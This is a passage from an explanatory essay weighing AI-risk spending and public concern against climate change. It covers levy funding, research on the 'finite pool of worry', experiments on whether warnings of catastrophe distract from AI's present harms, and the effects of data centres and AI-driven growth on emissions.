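AI companies could also pay. Mukunda cites a Columbia Business School estimate that the American AI buildout will cost about $9 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of $1.1 trillion a year. A 0.01% levy on that investment would raise about $110 million a year, enough to fund the whole CAISSI proposal. A 0.1% levy would raise about $1.1 billion a year, more than twice the high total for public spending on AI risk worldwide.

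Other industries already pay for their regulators. The North Sea Transition Authority takes in as much as it spends, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992. A regulator that depends on an industry's money may become reluctant to upset it. A compulsory levy carries less of this risk than the voluntary credits OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's biosecurity lab, because a company can't withdraw it after a bad test result. A levy on investment would also bring in less if the AI boom ended, while existing models would still need testing. A fee for each model tested would avoid part of that problem.

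A government could spend the levy on sea defences instead, so spending it on AI risk still leaves less for climate change. But the same is true of any other use of public money, including roads, so this is no special reason to take money for AI risk from the climate budget.

### The finite pool of worry

Attention is harder to expand than a budget. The House science committee, which approved the CAISSI bill, also oversees federal climate research, and the days it spends on hearings about one subject are unavailable for the other. The public's attention may be similarly limited. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The rival theory, affect generalisation, predicts that fear of one threat spreads to related ones.

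Early evidence suggested that people can only worry about so much at once. In Britain, Lorraine Whitmarsh found more doubt about climate change around the 2008 financial crisis than a few years earlier. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test of this idea, because it gave nearly everyone a new worry at the same time.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021). Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for Covid. School strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may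 have sustained concern, though few respondents had taken part in the protests.

People did talk about the climate much less. In the same study, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05% of the links Americans shared on Facebook each day in spring 2020. The share recovered briefly that autumn, most strongly in the western states, where wildfires were burning.

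Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite even if worry isn't. Their study is some of the best evidence against a limit on worry, and Weber, who proposed that limit, was one of them.

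*Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) reports the main contrary result. It applies a mathematical model that ecologists use for competing species to surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, treating each concern as a species. Growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, while growing concern about the environment often raised concern about the economy.

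But the surveys asked people to name at most two of the most important issues they personally faced. Someone who named health and the environment one year might lose their job and name health and unemployment the next, even if they were as worried about the environment as before. The model also uses each worry's share of all answers, and because the shares add up to 100%, one can rise only if others fall. The study is therefore better evidence that people's priorities compete than that people's worries do.

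The pandemic research suggests that alarming news about AI may lead people to read and talk less about the climate without caring less about it. An early sign of this came in September 2026, when Bhattacharya and Bera opened their climate newsletter by observing that much of the past week's global conversation had been about the dangers of AI.

A temporary loss of attention doesn't necessarily reduce spending. Global climate finance grew by 30% in 2021, the year after climate links almost disappeared from Facebook. It might have grown faster without the pandemic, but the banks, treaties and agencies behind it didn't depend on people sharing articles. Economic trouble also probably draws more attention away from climate change than AI does, since voters rank prices and jobs far above both.

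### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harm

Climate advocates such as Leah Stokes object to comparing a hypothetical disaster with one that is already killing people. A newspaper that covers human extinction from AI on its front page has less room to cover a heatwave, and politicians who attend a summit on future AI systems can look responsible without closing a coal plant. Some of the public agrees. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, looks at the 26% of Americans who rejected the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change.

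Critics of the AI industry make a similar complaint about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Researchers have tested this version of the complaint directly.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. People in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing, those in the second rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter,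 and those in the third rated all three.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

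One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss AI's present harms, but less evidence about the effect of months of such headlines.

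Hoes and Gilardi report no results for concern about climate change. They listed the importance of "other societal issues" among their outcomes, but the article covers only the risks and benefits of AI. Biased algorithms and extinction are also both AI risks, so a warning about one could easily remind people of the other but might not remind them of climate change.

The complaint concerns funding, expertise and regulators' attention as well as individual opinions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to these. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms, including environmental ones, less visible. A minister could remain just as worried about floods but spend less time on them in order to work on AI.

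*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The investment step matters most for the climate, because more investment means more data centres. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the boom. They suggest ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, which seems more likely. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but critics would still have to show that the warnings made a difference.

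The warnings could also be right. The damage a leaking roof is doing now is a poor reason to ignore a faulty gas boiler. Much of the harm that climate policy is meant to prevent is decades away, so advocates who want governments to act on forecasts for 2080 can't consistently dismiss AI risk just because it is in the future. They can still argue that the climate forecasts are much better.

### Data centres and emissions

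AI also adds to climate change. Data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka çevreye tehdit mi?*. If a new data centre keeps a coal plant open, emissions rise directly. If it buys the output of a new wind farm, the effect is harder to see, but that electricity can't replace coal power elsewhere.

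Public concern about AI's effect on the environment is rising quickly. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults in July 2026 in which 53% were very or extremely concerned, up from 41% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that 54% of adults considered data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The rise was slightly larger among Republicans, from 31% to 47%, than among Democrats.

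This concern is out of proportion to current emissions. Livestock cause far more warming than data centres do, but only about three in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll were as concerned about meat production or air travel, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Still, the concern gives people who worry about the climate and people who worry about AI a shared target in data centres. About six in ten adults would limit the number of new ones.

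Such a limit might slow both emissions and AI development, unless companies built elsewhere. Most other rules, such as requiring data centres to run entirely on solar power or models to pass safety tests, would help with only one of the problems.

The larger effect on the climate may come from economic growth. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model in which economic growth causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages the economy. In their version of the model, AI uses energy, makes other industries less polluting, helps people adapt to warming and speeds up growth. They compared a modest AI boom, similar to the one earlier computing produced, with one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

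| In 2100 | No AI boom | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GDP per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions under weak climate policy, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming under weak climate policy | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Best carbon tax, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |

Under weak climate policy, the damage from the extra warming cancels about a fifth of the economic gains from modest AI and a quarter of those from transformative AI. With the best carbon tax, it cancels less than 4% in both cases. Transformative AI also makes deeper emissions cuts worthwhile. The model's best policy leaves 23% of emissions in 2100 without AI and none with transformative AI.

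With modest AI, the best carbon tax is lower than without AI, because Ye and colleagues assume that AI will help people adapt to climate change, for instance through better flood warnings. If it doesn't, stricter emissions cuts are best with modest AI too. Keeping warming below 2°C requires faster cuts with either kind of AI.

The emissions figures are probably too high, since the model's weak climate policy leads to about 3.4°C of warming even without AI, compared with 2.6°C under current policies. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The result also complicates the case for moving effort away from climate change on the grounds that AI will soon transform the world. If the transformation goes well, the economy could grow much faster, and climate policy would have more emissions to cut.

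In the model, with transformative AI, keeping warming below 2°C raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%, because a less damaged economy makes AI more profitable. Ye and colleagues treat this as good news for both AI and the climate, but their model includes no chance of an AI catastrophe. If there is a risk of losing control of AI, successful climate policy could increase the need for AI safety work.
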